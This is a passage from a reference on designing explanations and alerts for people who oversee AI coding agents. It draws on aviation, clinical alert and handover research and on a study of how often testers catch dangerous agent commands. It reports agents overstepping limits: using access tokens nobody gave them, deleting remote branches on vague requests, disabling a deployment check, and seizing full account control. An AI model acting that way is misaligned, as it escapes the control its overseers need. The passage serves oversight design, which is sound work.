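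| Grade | Color | What the crew must do | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Red | Know at once and respond at once | Engine fire |
| Caution | Amber or yellow | Know at once and respond afterwards | Loss of one hydraulic system |
| Advisory | Any color except red or green | Know, and perhaps respond later | Failure of one fuel pump |

The crew can judge from the grade how much attention to give an alert before they read about the fault. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing, while an advisory can appear silently on a screen. The rule also requires alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and decide what, if anything, to do. Designers must keep false and unnecessary alerts to a minimum, and manufacturers hold back many alerts during the busiest part of takeoff, when reading about a minor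 fault would be more dangerous than the fault itself.

Severity and urgency are easy to confuse. An AI agent's attempt to publish a confidential file could be very serious, but once a classifier has blocked it, nothing gets worse if the user finishes typing a sentence before responding. By the aviation standard, that is a caution at most. An agent that has already published the file and is still running would justify a warning. If a system shows both in the same red box in the middle of the screen, the user can't tell from the grade how soon they need to act, which is the most useful information it could provide.

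### Air France 447

Grading alerts doesn't guarantee that the crew will understand them. On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. An airplane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the airplane climbed, lost speed and stalled within about a minute. It hit the water four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

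The pilots received many alerts. They noticed and said aloud that they had lost the speed indications. But the messages on their central display listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control mode, and no message showed that the speed readings disagreed. The crew had to work out the common cause while hand-flying an airplane at high altitude, at night, in turbulence. They never began the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

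The stall warning, a recorded voice saying "stall" and a harsh chirping sound, once sounded for 54 seconds without a break. Neither pilot mentioned it. The BEA gave several possible reasons. The pilots had had little exposure to stalls in training. The warning had sounded briefly at the start of the emergency, when it could have seemed false. No visual display confirmed it. The pilots might have mistaken the symptoms for flying too fast, and the guidance bars on their screens at times seemed to support what they were doing.

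When the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings the warning depended on, and it stopped even though the airplane was still deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. Anyone using the warning to judge whether an action was helping would have concluded that lowering the nose made things worse.

The BEA described a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation," a phrase Dekker would dislike. But it also named the obstacles the crew had faced, most of which someone other than the crew can fix. In Endsley's terms, the main failure was probably in comprehension, although a person under extreme stress may also stop hearing an alarm, and we can't tell from the cockpit recording which happened.

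The list of consequences is the more instructive fault for someone designing explanations. An AI agent that loses its connection to a service may trigger a blocked command, a permission error and a failed retry within seconds. Three accurate messages about these would leave the overseer to work out the cause, as the pilots had to. One message naming the lost connection would be more useful, if the system had established that as the cause. Otherwise, it would be better to group the three events and state that the cause is unknown.

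### Infection in newborns

Some dangers set off no alarm, so an experienced person has to put the signs together. Premature babies can die of an infection within hours, and early on they show little that an instrument would flag. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care for *Critical Decision Method*. The nurses could often tell that a baby was becoming infected before blood tests showed it, but when asked how they knew, they tended to credit intuition or experience.

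The researchers used the interview method that Klein's team had developed with fire officers, and it revealed specific signs that general questions had not. Of the 70 cues the nurses used, 25 did not appear in the medical and nursing literature of the time, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Klein's *The Power of Intuition* retells a case that shows why single cues were not enough. A nurse in training was caring for a premature baby who was a little sleepy and whose temperature had drifted down, so she turned up the heat in the incubator. The baby's heel was still bleeding slightly where it had been pricked for a blood sample. An experienced nurse walked past and noticed that the baby's color was off and the belly looked a little rounded. She asked about the temperature and the heel, then went straight to a doctor, who started antibiotics. Tests later confirmed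 an infection.

The trainee had noticed most of the signs and had a harmless explanation for each one. Premature babies are often sleepy, and incubators sometimes need adjusting. Each time she added heat, the temperature reading improved, which hid part of the problem. The experienced nurse saw the signs, including the drift over several hours, as one pattern.

An overseer can misread an agent's log in the same way. A failed upload, a search for other places to put a file and a request for wider permissions each have innocent explanations. If a safety system reports only the action it finally blocked, the overseer misses the events that led up to it, like a nurse who sees a baby's bleeding heel but not its falling temperature. Researchers would need cases of misbehaving agents to learn whether these particular events form a dangerous pattern, just as the nurses' cues had to come from sick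 babies.

The study has the same weakness as the fire interviews. The nurses knew how each case had ended, so they might have given more weight to signs that turned out to be right. The interviews also don't show how often the same cluster appeared in healthy babies, so nobody can work out a false alarm rate from them. Klein's colleagues later found similar cues with nurses at another hospital, which makes it less likely that the list was specific to one unit, but their finding doesn't provide a false alarm rate either.

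### Alerts that clinicians override

Hospitals also try to catch danger with automatic messages. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs and test results, and may interrupt with an alert. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

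Clinicians are sometimes right to override an alert. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, looked at 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians had overridden 52.6%. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about 53% to be appropriate. For allergy alerts, they judged 92% of the overrides appropriate, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. For alerts about patients with weak kidneys, the figure was 12%. Yet clinicians overrode both kinds at similar rates, between 77% and 78%.

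I think this is the most worrying result in the hospital literature for anyone who oversees AI agents. Researchers could not have found it from the override rate alone. The high approval rate Anthropic reported for Claude Code has the same limitation, because we can't tell from it which approvals were bad.

The number of alerts seems to be part of the cause. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied how primary care clinicians responded to reminders about things such as overdue tests. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. Acceptance also fell when reminders about the same patient were repeated. The study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders are usually sicker and take up more of the doctor's time, so the number of reminders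 may not account for the whole drop.

Some hospitals have borrowed the aviation approach. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared two academic hospitals that used the same information about dangerous drug combinations. One hospital graded its alerts by severity, and the other interrupted doctors the same way for every alert. Doctors at the first hospital accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the second.

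The 100% is weak evidence for grading, because the software at the graded site did not let doctors go ahead with the most severe combinations. Moderately severe alerts are better evidence, because doctors could override them at both hospitals. Doctors accepted 29% of these alerts with grading and 10% without. Grading probably helped, but the two hospitals may differ in many other ways, and doctors dismissed most of these alerts even with grading. The study did not measure whether patients came to less harm.

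### Handing over a patient

When one doctor goes home and another takes over, the newcomer has to understand a dozen or more patients in a few minutes. This is the closest tested case to a layered explanation of risk. I-PASS, a program developed in children's hospitals, gives each handover a fixed order:

- Illness severity: whether the patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher", someone who may get worse.
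- Patient summary: why the patient is in the hospital, what has happened so far and the current plan.
- Action list: what the incoming doctor has to do, and by when.
- Situation awareness and contingency planning: what might happen, and what to do if it does.
- Synthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions.

Clinicians give a one-word severity rating before any detail, much like the grade of a cockpit alert. The reasons follow, and the full medical record stays available to anyone who needs it. The "watcher" category is based on a forecast, so it can apply to a patient who looks fine at the moment.

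*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested the I-PASS handoff program at nine hospitals, using 10,740 admissions from before and after its introduction. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable harm stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that errors fell because the hospitals admitted healthier children in the later period. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

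Unlike the fire studies and the nurse interviews, these results measure effects on harm. But the hospitals had no comparison group over the same period, so other improvements could have contributed, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine. The program also included workshops, role play, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to change habits, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the order of the information. The headings are the easiest part for a software team to copy, but they may not produce the same benefit alone.

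A doctor handing over a patient has examined them, wants them to do well and can answer questions on the spot, whereas an AI agent explaining its own blocked action is the system whose judgement is in doubt. Plausible AI explanations can mislead clinicians, so the receiver's questions may matter even more when the explanation comes from an AI agent.

### Time and attention in an explanation

A commander in the fire studies could walk around a burning building and see that the fire had moved, but an overseer may get an explanation that covers only one moment. The user with the blocked upload, for example, sees only the moment picked out by the classifier. If the user knew that the agent had tried the internal drive, then the public site, and was now looking for another route, they could see where things were heading. Researchers have built displays for automated systems around Endsley's three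 levels for this purpose, with a separate place for the system's predictions.

The overseer can also check a forecast against what happens. If the forecast is that the agent will probably retry the internal drive, but the agent opens a file-sharing site instead, the failed expectation gives the overseer a reason to think again, as one did for the commander at the plastics factory. The I-PASS contingency plan adds what to do in that case, which someone decides in advance, while there is still time to think.

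Every such message takes attention from something else, though, and the hospital figures suggest that people soon start to ration their attention. A team that adds a forecast to each of forty daily alerts may well get less out of its overseers than a team that sends four. To cut the number safely, a team needs to know which alerts people are right to ignore. The override rate doesn't show this, so someone has to judge a sample of the dismissed alerts one by one, as Nanji and colleagues did.

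## Finding out whether overseers can recognise a dangerous AI action

Anyone who reviews dismissed alerts, or decides whether a block was right, must be able to tell a dangerous action from a harmless one. Neonatal nurses learn to recognise danger over years of looking after sick babies. Most overseers of AI agents have no comparable experience, so a designer should find out what they can already judge before writing the explanation.

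### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career as a psychologist showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein spent his showing how well it can work. In 2009 they published a joint paper on when to trust a professional's intuition, having expected to disagree and found that they mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set two conditions:

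- The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next.
- The person must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

Burning buildings meet the first condition, because a building that is about to collapse very probably gives early signs. Share prices don't meet it, because if public information could predict that a share would rise, the price would already reflect it. Even a trader with decades of practice therefore has no valid cues to learn.

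Overseers may feel able to spot danger when they can't, so asking them isn't enough. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he still felt he understood each candidate as well as before. According to Kahneman and Klein, people often feel confident because their information is consistent, even when it is poor, and they can't tell by introspection whether an intuition came from skill or from a mental shortcut.

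Skill at one part of a job doesn't guarantee skill at the rest. Auditors who are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it normal. An agent overseer's skill therefore has to be checked separately for each kind of danger, since someone who reads code expertly may know very little about cloud permissions.

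### How AI oversight measures up

Dangerous agent actions seem to have some recurring cues. In examples that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, agents treated a vague request as permission for something irreversible, searched for access tokens that nobody had given them for the task, or guessed which of several jobs a user wanted to cancel. An overseer could see all of these by comparing the user's request with the agent's command.

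Other cues go out of date. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, some of whom watched for unusually long runs. One had noticed that the agent started doing unrequested things after 30 minutes or an hour. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and developers now leave newer models running for hours. Models also change quickly, and Anthropic's two 2026 articles on auto mode alone mention Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 5. Cues about what an action does, such as whether anyone can undo it or who will see the result, should last longer than cues about how a particular model fails. A team would still have to recheck its cues with each new model.

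The second condition is harder to meet. If an overseer answers 100 prompts on each of 250 working days, and one action in a thousand is dangerous, they will face 25 dangerous actions a year. An overseer who caught 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's paid testers did, would recognise three or four. To test its classifier, even Anthropic collected only 52 real cases of its agent overreaching.

The feedback overseers get is even worse. After they approve a dangerous command, the work may carry on just as it does after a harmless one. A leaked access token, for example, does no visible damage until somebody uses it. If they uphold a block, the action never runs, so nobody finds out whether it would have hurt anyone.

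People can learn the wrong lesson from some feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. An overseer who approves everything, or one who upholds every block, will also see a long run of apparent successes.

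People who review only blocked actions have a better chance of learning to recognise dangerous ones. In the worked example near the start of this reference, about one in six blocked actions was dangerous, so these reviewers would see dangerous cases far more often than they would among ordinary prompts. But they will learn from those cases only if someone tells them afterwards which actions were dangerous.

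### What 1,053 testers caught

In a study it published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how well people recognise dangerous AI actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

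The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
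| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The second row matters most to anyone hoping that a person will catch what the classifier misses. Testers stopped 6 (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the classifier. Adding their judgement to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also did worse later in sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the command at random. If it didn't, some of the drop could reflect which testers were still working after 50 prompts.

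Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and someone guarding their own production database might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and these testers still approved 86% of the dangerous commands. The article gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, so we don't know what share of harmless commands the classifier blocked along with catching so many dangerous ones. An earlier version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which suggests the share was small.

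The classifier blocked 89% of these commands, so they almost certainly carried usable signs of danger. The testers probably either didn't read the prompts or didn't understand what they read, and the study can't show which.

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so users evidently can push back on an agent. Plans come up less often, when the user is already thinking about the task, and describe the work in terms the user chose. However, a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and nobody planted dangerous plans to see how many people would catch, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users recognise a dangerous plan.

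### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is for the rare times it fails.

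When an agent takes over a task, the person overseeing it spends less time looking for evidence and weighing alternatives. Their knowledge of the task fades, they lose track of what the agent is doing, and they start approving its proposals because they read smoothly. If the developer then trains new models on those approvals, the models may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that a tired person will approve. Better explanations alone wouldn't prevent this, because using them takes the same skills the person is losing.

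This is a position paper, and some links in its argument are better supported than others. Much of the evidence on lost skills comes from people who use AI for other purposes, such as writing essays, or from users' own reports. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop only as a possibility. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study does not show a loss of skill either. A tester who stops reading after 50 prompts may recover by the next morning, whereas lost skill would show up as a decline over months on cases of similar difficulty.

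Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point is sound, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new ones do. This looks like some adaptation, but it doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments.

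The 17 developers interviewed put a lot of effort into drafting a plan with the agent. Several then treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent had done and checked the plan instead of the work, which is one of the habits that worry Mitchell and colleagues. "I don't care what it does in between," one developer said. The developers rarely watched in real time, partly because they gave the agents small tasks.

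The blocked upload shows where this habit can fail. The plan might have read "upload the report to the internal drive," and a user who checked it would have found nothing wrong. The danger arose only when the upload failed and the agent improvised. An overseer who trusts the plan knows least about the steps that aren't in it.

Another developer had recently shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit." Kahneman and Klein warn about this sort of confidence. Someone new to a language hasn't yet learned what bad code in it looks like.

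The sample was small, and 12 of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Passi co-wrote both papers, so the second isn't independent support for the first. Other developers seem warier. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found developers keeping the plan in view throughout the work rather than trusting the agent to remember it. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Knowing about the risk doesn't mean they can catch the bugs.

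### Learning which cues good overseers use

Some overseers will be better than others at recognising a dangerous AI action, and a designer needs to know what the better ones notice. Asking them directly rarely works, and manuals leave a lot out. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who used a rule that no official procedure would include. She predicted when fog would lift by looking towards downtown and counting the floors she could see. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by ten in the morning, pilots wouldn't take off until after lunch.

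The critical decision method, the interview technique used in the studies of fire commanders and neonatal nurses, draws out such knowledge. The interviewer takes the expert through one difficult incident several times, going deeper each time. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes what may be the nearest precedent for agent reviewers, a study that used the method with programmers expert at debugging complex systems.

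A team first needs to find the experts. Hoffman recommends combining evidence from people's careers, measures of their performance and their colleagues' opinions. For agent oversight, performance should count most, because few people have long careers in it and confidence is a poor guide to skill. The team could test candidates on past blocks that it already knows to be right or mistaken, then interview those who do best on both hit rate and false alarm rate. If nobody does better than guessing, there is no expertise to draw out yet, and the team should turn to the remedies described later.

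*Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) describes the interview in four passes, called sweeps. The questions below adapt these sweeps for a reviewer of blocked agent actions.

| Sweep | What the interviewer does | Sample questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose an incident | Asks for one hard case and listens to the whole story | Can you remember a block that you found hard to judge? What happened, from start to finish? |
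| 2. Check the timeline | Retells the story, invites corrections and marks the turning points | What had the agent done before the block? When did you change your mind about it? |
| 3. Ask deeper questions | Returns to each turning point | What did you notice first? What did you expect the agent to do next? Was anything missing that you would normally see? What else could have explained it? |
| 4. Ask "what if?" | Changes the facts or the person | If the website had been private, would you have approved? What would a new reviewer have missed? What would you do differently now? |

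The first sweep must cover an incident in which the reviewer personally made a decision that affected the outcome. The interviewer interrupts only to bring the reviewer back to the incident. Brown and colleagues also advise asking what happened before the story's apparent beginning and after its apparent end. With agents, the cause often comes before the apparent beginning, such as a failed upload ten minutes before the block.

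The interviewer starts the second sweep by saying that their notes probably contain mistakes, which makes it easier for the expert to correct them. In one study of emergency commanders, the interviewer asked them to imagine a Hollywood film of the incident and pick its key scenes. Agent reviewers have an advantage over those commanders because a log records exactly what the agent did and when. The interviewer should probably hold back the log until the reviewer has told the story from memory. Otherwise the reviewer may describe what the log contains instead of what they noticed at the time.

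Most of the cues come from the third sweep. A reviewer who says that an action "looked wrong" hasn't yet given the designer anything to use. Asking what they expected instead might reveal that the user's request named an internal destination but the agent's command contained a public web address. An explanation should show the two side by side.

The "what if?" questions in the fourth sweep help find the limits of a cue. In *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases*, Islam, Weir and colleagues (2015) asked ten specialists what they would have done if the patient had caught a different pathogen. Cases were harder for these doctors when the clinical picture didn't fit any pattern they knew, and they often responded by watching and waiting instead of prescribing at once. A reviewer of a blocked action can usually wait too, since the action has already stopped, so the interviewer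 should ask reviewers when they chose to wait and what they were waiting to see.

A designer can also interview people with less experience about similar incidents and compare their answers with the experts'. *Understanding Clinician Macrocognition* compared answers from specialists in congenital heart disease and emergency doctors to learn what a decision support system should give the emergency doctors.

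The method takes time. The study of emergency commanders collected more than 51 hours of interviews from 31 people. As with the fire commanders, the method doesn't show whether the experts were right, so a team should treat every cue from the interviews as a candidate and count how often it appears in dangerous cases and in harmless ones.

### When the expertise is missing

Training can supply some of the practice that the job doesn't. After the neonatal studies, Klein's colleagues turned the nurses' cues into a program that taught new nurses to spot early signs of infection. *Decision making on the London incident ground* (Burke and Hendry, 1997) applied the critical decision method to a recent London Fire Brigade incident and discussed how to turn the results into simulations for assessing officers.

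The material for agent oversight could come from past incidents. A trainee sees the record up to the block, decides whether the block was right, and names the cues they relied on. An expert then explains their own judgement and what the investigation found. The set needs harmless cases that resemble the dangerous ones, or trainees will learn to call everything dangerous. The incidents below come from Anthropic's examples, and the harmless versions are invented.

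| Incident | Possible cue | Harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to "clean up old branches," the agent tried to delete branches on a remote server | A vague request led to a deletion | The user had listed those remote branches by name |
| After a login error, the agent searched files for other access tokens | Nobody had provided those tokens for this task | The user had told the agent which token to use |
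| Asked to "cancel my job," the agent chose the job with the most similar name | The agent guessed the target | The agent had started that job itself earlier |
| After a deployment failed a check, the agent retried with the check turned off | The agent removed a safeguard | The user had asked it to skip that check, knowing it was broken |

Brown and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 studies of training designed from expert interviews and related methods. It found an average benefit of 0.87 standard deviations, which is a large effect. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average person with the training would outscore about 81% of those without it. But much of this work has been in fields such as medicine, aviation and the military, where instructors have had far longer than in AI oversight to learn what the right answers are.

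Training will wear off if overseers get no feedback in their daily work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among real agent outputs, much as Anthropic's vendor did, and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They also recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. They warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to evaluate performance. Reviewers who fear this may start blocking anything that looks like a test.

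Overseers also need to know the base rate, which is how common dangerous actions are among those they see. Suppose a cue appears in 80% of dangerous actions and 10% of harmless ones. If one blocked action in six is dangerous, then out of 600 blocked actions, the cue appears in 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 50 of the 500 harmless ones, so about 62% of those with the cue are dangerous. If only one action in a thousand is dangerous, as might be true of everything the agent does, less than 1% of actions with the cue are dangerous. An overseer who learned the cue from blocked actions and applied it to every prompt would raise more than a hundred false alarms for each dangerous action caught.

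To supply base rates, a team needs experts to judge a sample of past blocks, preferably for each rule separately. An overseer could then learn, for example, that most blocks for sending data outside were right but most blocks for cancelling jobs were mistaken. The team needs to update the figures whenever the agent or the classifier changes.

Sometimes it is better to give the judgement to someone else, as the chiefs at the oil pumping station eventually did. Because expertise is fractionated, the right person depends on the danger. A database administrator can say what a deletion would destroy, but only the user can say what they meant by "clean up." Mitchell and colleagues add that the person who approves an action shouldn't benefit from its approval. By that standard, the user with the blocked upload shouldn't approve it, since they want the report delivered.

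An automatic check is another option. Kahneman and Klein found that algorithms clearly outperform people in two situations. In the first, such as predicting which borrowers will default, the cues are so weak that only a perfectly consistent judge can use them. In the second, the cues are so reliable that people err mainly when their attention lapses. The plainly dangerous commands in Anthropic's test seem to fit the second situation, so it makes sense to have a classifier check for them.

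Kahneman and Klein also list what an algorithm needs, including a reliable measure of the right answer, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change. Agent oversight is weak on all of these, so the check needs constant upkeep. The safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier, whose miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. People still have to supervise the algorithm, and Kahneman and Klein note that supervisors tend to become passive when an algorithm is in charge.

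Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is consistent with its study, which tested people working through a stream of routine prompts. Examining a single database migration is a different task, though the study doesn't show how well people would do it. Users can also make up for the classifier's weakness at judging consent, since they may still know whether they asked for a command even if they can't tell whether it is dangerous.

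## Writing the first layer, read in seconds

In Klein's model, a fire commander who recognises a situation also knows which cues to look for, what to expect, which goals are plausible and what action is typical. An overseer who has seen only a few dangerous agent actions won't know these things from memory, so the first layer has to supply as much of this as it can. It has to be very short, because adults read silently at roughly 240 words a minute and need about ten seconds to read 40 words.

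### Four fields

A designer can create four fields to fill in for each intervention. One is based on the kind of situation the expert recognises, and the others are based on three of these products: the cues, the expectancies and the typical action.

| Field | What it stands in for | Blocked upload |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of situation this is | The familiar type an expert would recognise | A report on its way to a public website |
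| Which cues show it | The signs an expert would notice | The upload to the internal drive failed, and the agent then chose a public destination |
| What will happen next if nobody acts | The expert's expectancy | The report stays undelivered |
| What the system has done and can still undo | The starting point for choosing an action | The check stopped the upload before it ran, so this attempt left nothing to undo |

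The first layer has no field for goals because the overseer usually knows the goal already. The cues still reflect the goal, since a public website is a warning sign only if the user wanted the report kept inside the company.

The kind of situation comes first because the rest follows from it, as it did at the laundry chute fire. Cues belong in the message because an overseer can't check a label alone, and the neonatal nurses' experience suggests showing more than one cue. A public destination may be innocent, but it is more suspicious when the agent chose it after an internal one failed. The message includes a forecast so that the overseer can check it against later events. The last field matters because a stopped upload and a finished one need different responses.

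All four fields are inferred from research on commanders and nurses who observed fires and babies directly. Nobody tested whether a message with these fields improved their judgment.

Practice with ordinary warning labels offers some support. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Developing Effective Warnings for the Workplace* (2003), a warning should explain the hazard, the consequences of ignoring it and how people can protect themselves. These overlap with three of the fields but leave out the cue. An overseer needs the cue to decide whether the danger is real. Someone reading a label on a machine doesn't have to make that decision, because the blade is always there.

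### Command, rule or consequence

A message about a blocked action could describe the danger by giving the command the agent tried to run, the rule it broke or what would have happened. Users are most likely to read whichever the designer puts first. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, and 33.6% said they skim them. About a quarter focus on the command or title, and 31.8% check which file the request names. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share of skimmers is probably higher.

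The command is a poor choice for the top line because the same command can be harmless or destructive. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) demonstrates this with pairs of tasks that have the same request and command, but the command runs a dangerous tool in one task and a harmless tool in the other. AI reviewers that judged by the text blocked both. Reviewers that also had a prediction of what the command would do let less harm through but still blocked the harmless tasks. Only reviewers that saw the actual effects, because the system had run the command first, both let less harm through and blocked fewer harmless tasks.

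The reviewers were AI models, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. But a person who reads only the command would also lack the information needed to judge it. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own classifier: the same upload of code can be routine or a leak, depending on where the code goes. The classifier now checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the action runs, so a designer could show that result without having an AI model write anything.

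An overseer can only predict what a blocked action would have done. A developer can rehearse a file deletion on a copy, but probably can't rehearse publishing a report on a real website. The first layer should therefore state only consequences that follow directly from known facts. If the site is public, the layer can include "Anyone could read it", but it shouldn't include "This would leak company secrets" unless the system knows the report contains them.

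A rule name such as "Data Exfiltration" tells the overseer how the classifier categorized the action, but a reader who doesn't know the term learns almost nothing from it. *Why AI systems need to explain themselves*, from the British security research centre CREST, argues that an explanation should account for the consequences of a decision as well as the algorithm and data behind it. The rule can go in the reasons layer, for readers who want to contest the block or fix a rule that misfires.

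### Showing the cue or a risk score

A score such as "risk 8 out of 10" is short and easy to compare across messages, but it leaves out the facts the overseer could check. The user with the blocked upload can confirm that a website is public and say whether they wanted the report there, but they can't check an 8. If the classifier has wrongly assumed that the user didn't consent, the score will be wrong too, and the user won't see why.

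There is little direct evidence on this choice. The closest is a pilot in *From psychological traits to safety warnings* (2023), in which 16 people decided whether to apply automation rules for a smart home. Some saw a warning label that only named the category of risk, while others saw a detailed explanation. Of those who saw the explanation, 62.5% said it had influenced their decision and made the problem clear, compared with 37.5% of those who saw the label. If the groups were equal in size, that is five people against three, a difference that could easily be chance. The pilot also compared labels with explanations rather than scores with cues, and being influenced by a warning isn't the same as judging correctly.

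People who oversee agents ask for specifics. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched agents operate websites designed to manipulate visitors. One complained that the agent should have highlighted "the important terms" instead of showing a long account of its thoughts. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and often missed what it did. A first layer that shows the decisive fact would save them some of this switching.

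Scores may still be useful for sorting. A team with forty blocked actions to review could use them to decide which to open first, then see the cues for each action when they open it.

### Stating the departure from the request

Overseers pay attention when an agent does something they didn't expect. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63.6% said they check unexpected requests more closely, and 67.3% said they are less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task. But they can only react to a mismatch they notice, and someone who gave an instruction an hour ago may not remember exactly what they asked for. The message should therefore show the instruction next to what the agent tried to do.

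Another case from Anthropic fits this form well. A user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to take a role with full administrative control of the account. Neither the request nor the action looks alarming alone, because administrators routinely grant such roles. Side by side, "asked for read-only billing access" and "tried to take full control of the account" need hardly any explanation.

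The form works less well when the request was vague. If someone asked an agent to "clean up old branches", a summary such as "You asked to delete old branches" presents the agent's interpretation as the user's request. The message should quote the user's words when they are short enough and let the user decide what they covered.

Showing departures can also make overseers too cautious. People in the dark patterns study often ended a task when the agent did something they didn't expect, such as not scrolling down to read the full terms and conditions. This caution made them less vulnerable to manipulation, but it also left tasks unfinished. Agents often have good reasons to change course, so an overseer who treats every change as a threat will have a high false alarm rate.

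### Severity, urgency and certainty

Browser warnings offer the best measurements of what visual emphasis can do. In the mid-2010s, a team at Google redesigned the warning Chrome shows when it can't confirm that a connection is private. Slides by Adrienne Porter Felt of the Chrome security team give results for three designs, each with a sample of more than 4,000. Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success* identifies each design.

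| Design | Share of users who stayed off the site |
|---|---|
| Existing Chrome warning | 30.9% |
| First redesign | 32.1% |
| Final redesign | 58.3% |

The final design made the safe choice attractive and the risky one hard to see, which Felt calls opinionated design. She graded the old warning B for clear instruction and F for how it presented the two choices. The new one got a C for clear instruction and an A for both choices, and it nearly doubled the share of people who followed the advice. The team had also lowered the text from an eleventh-grade to a sixth-grade reading level, but eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* reports that this barely improved understanding of the threat.

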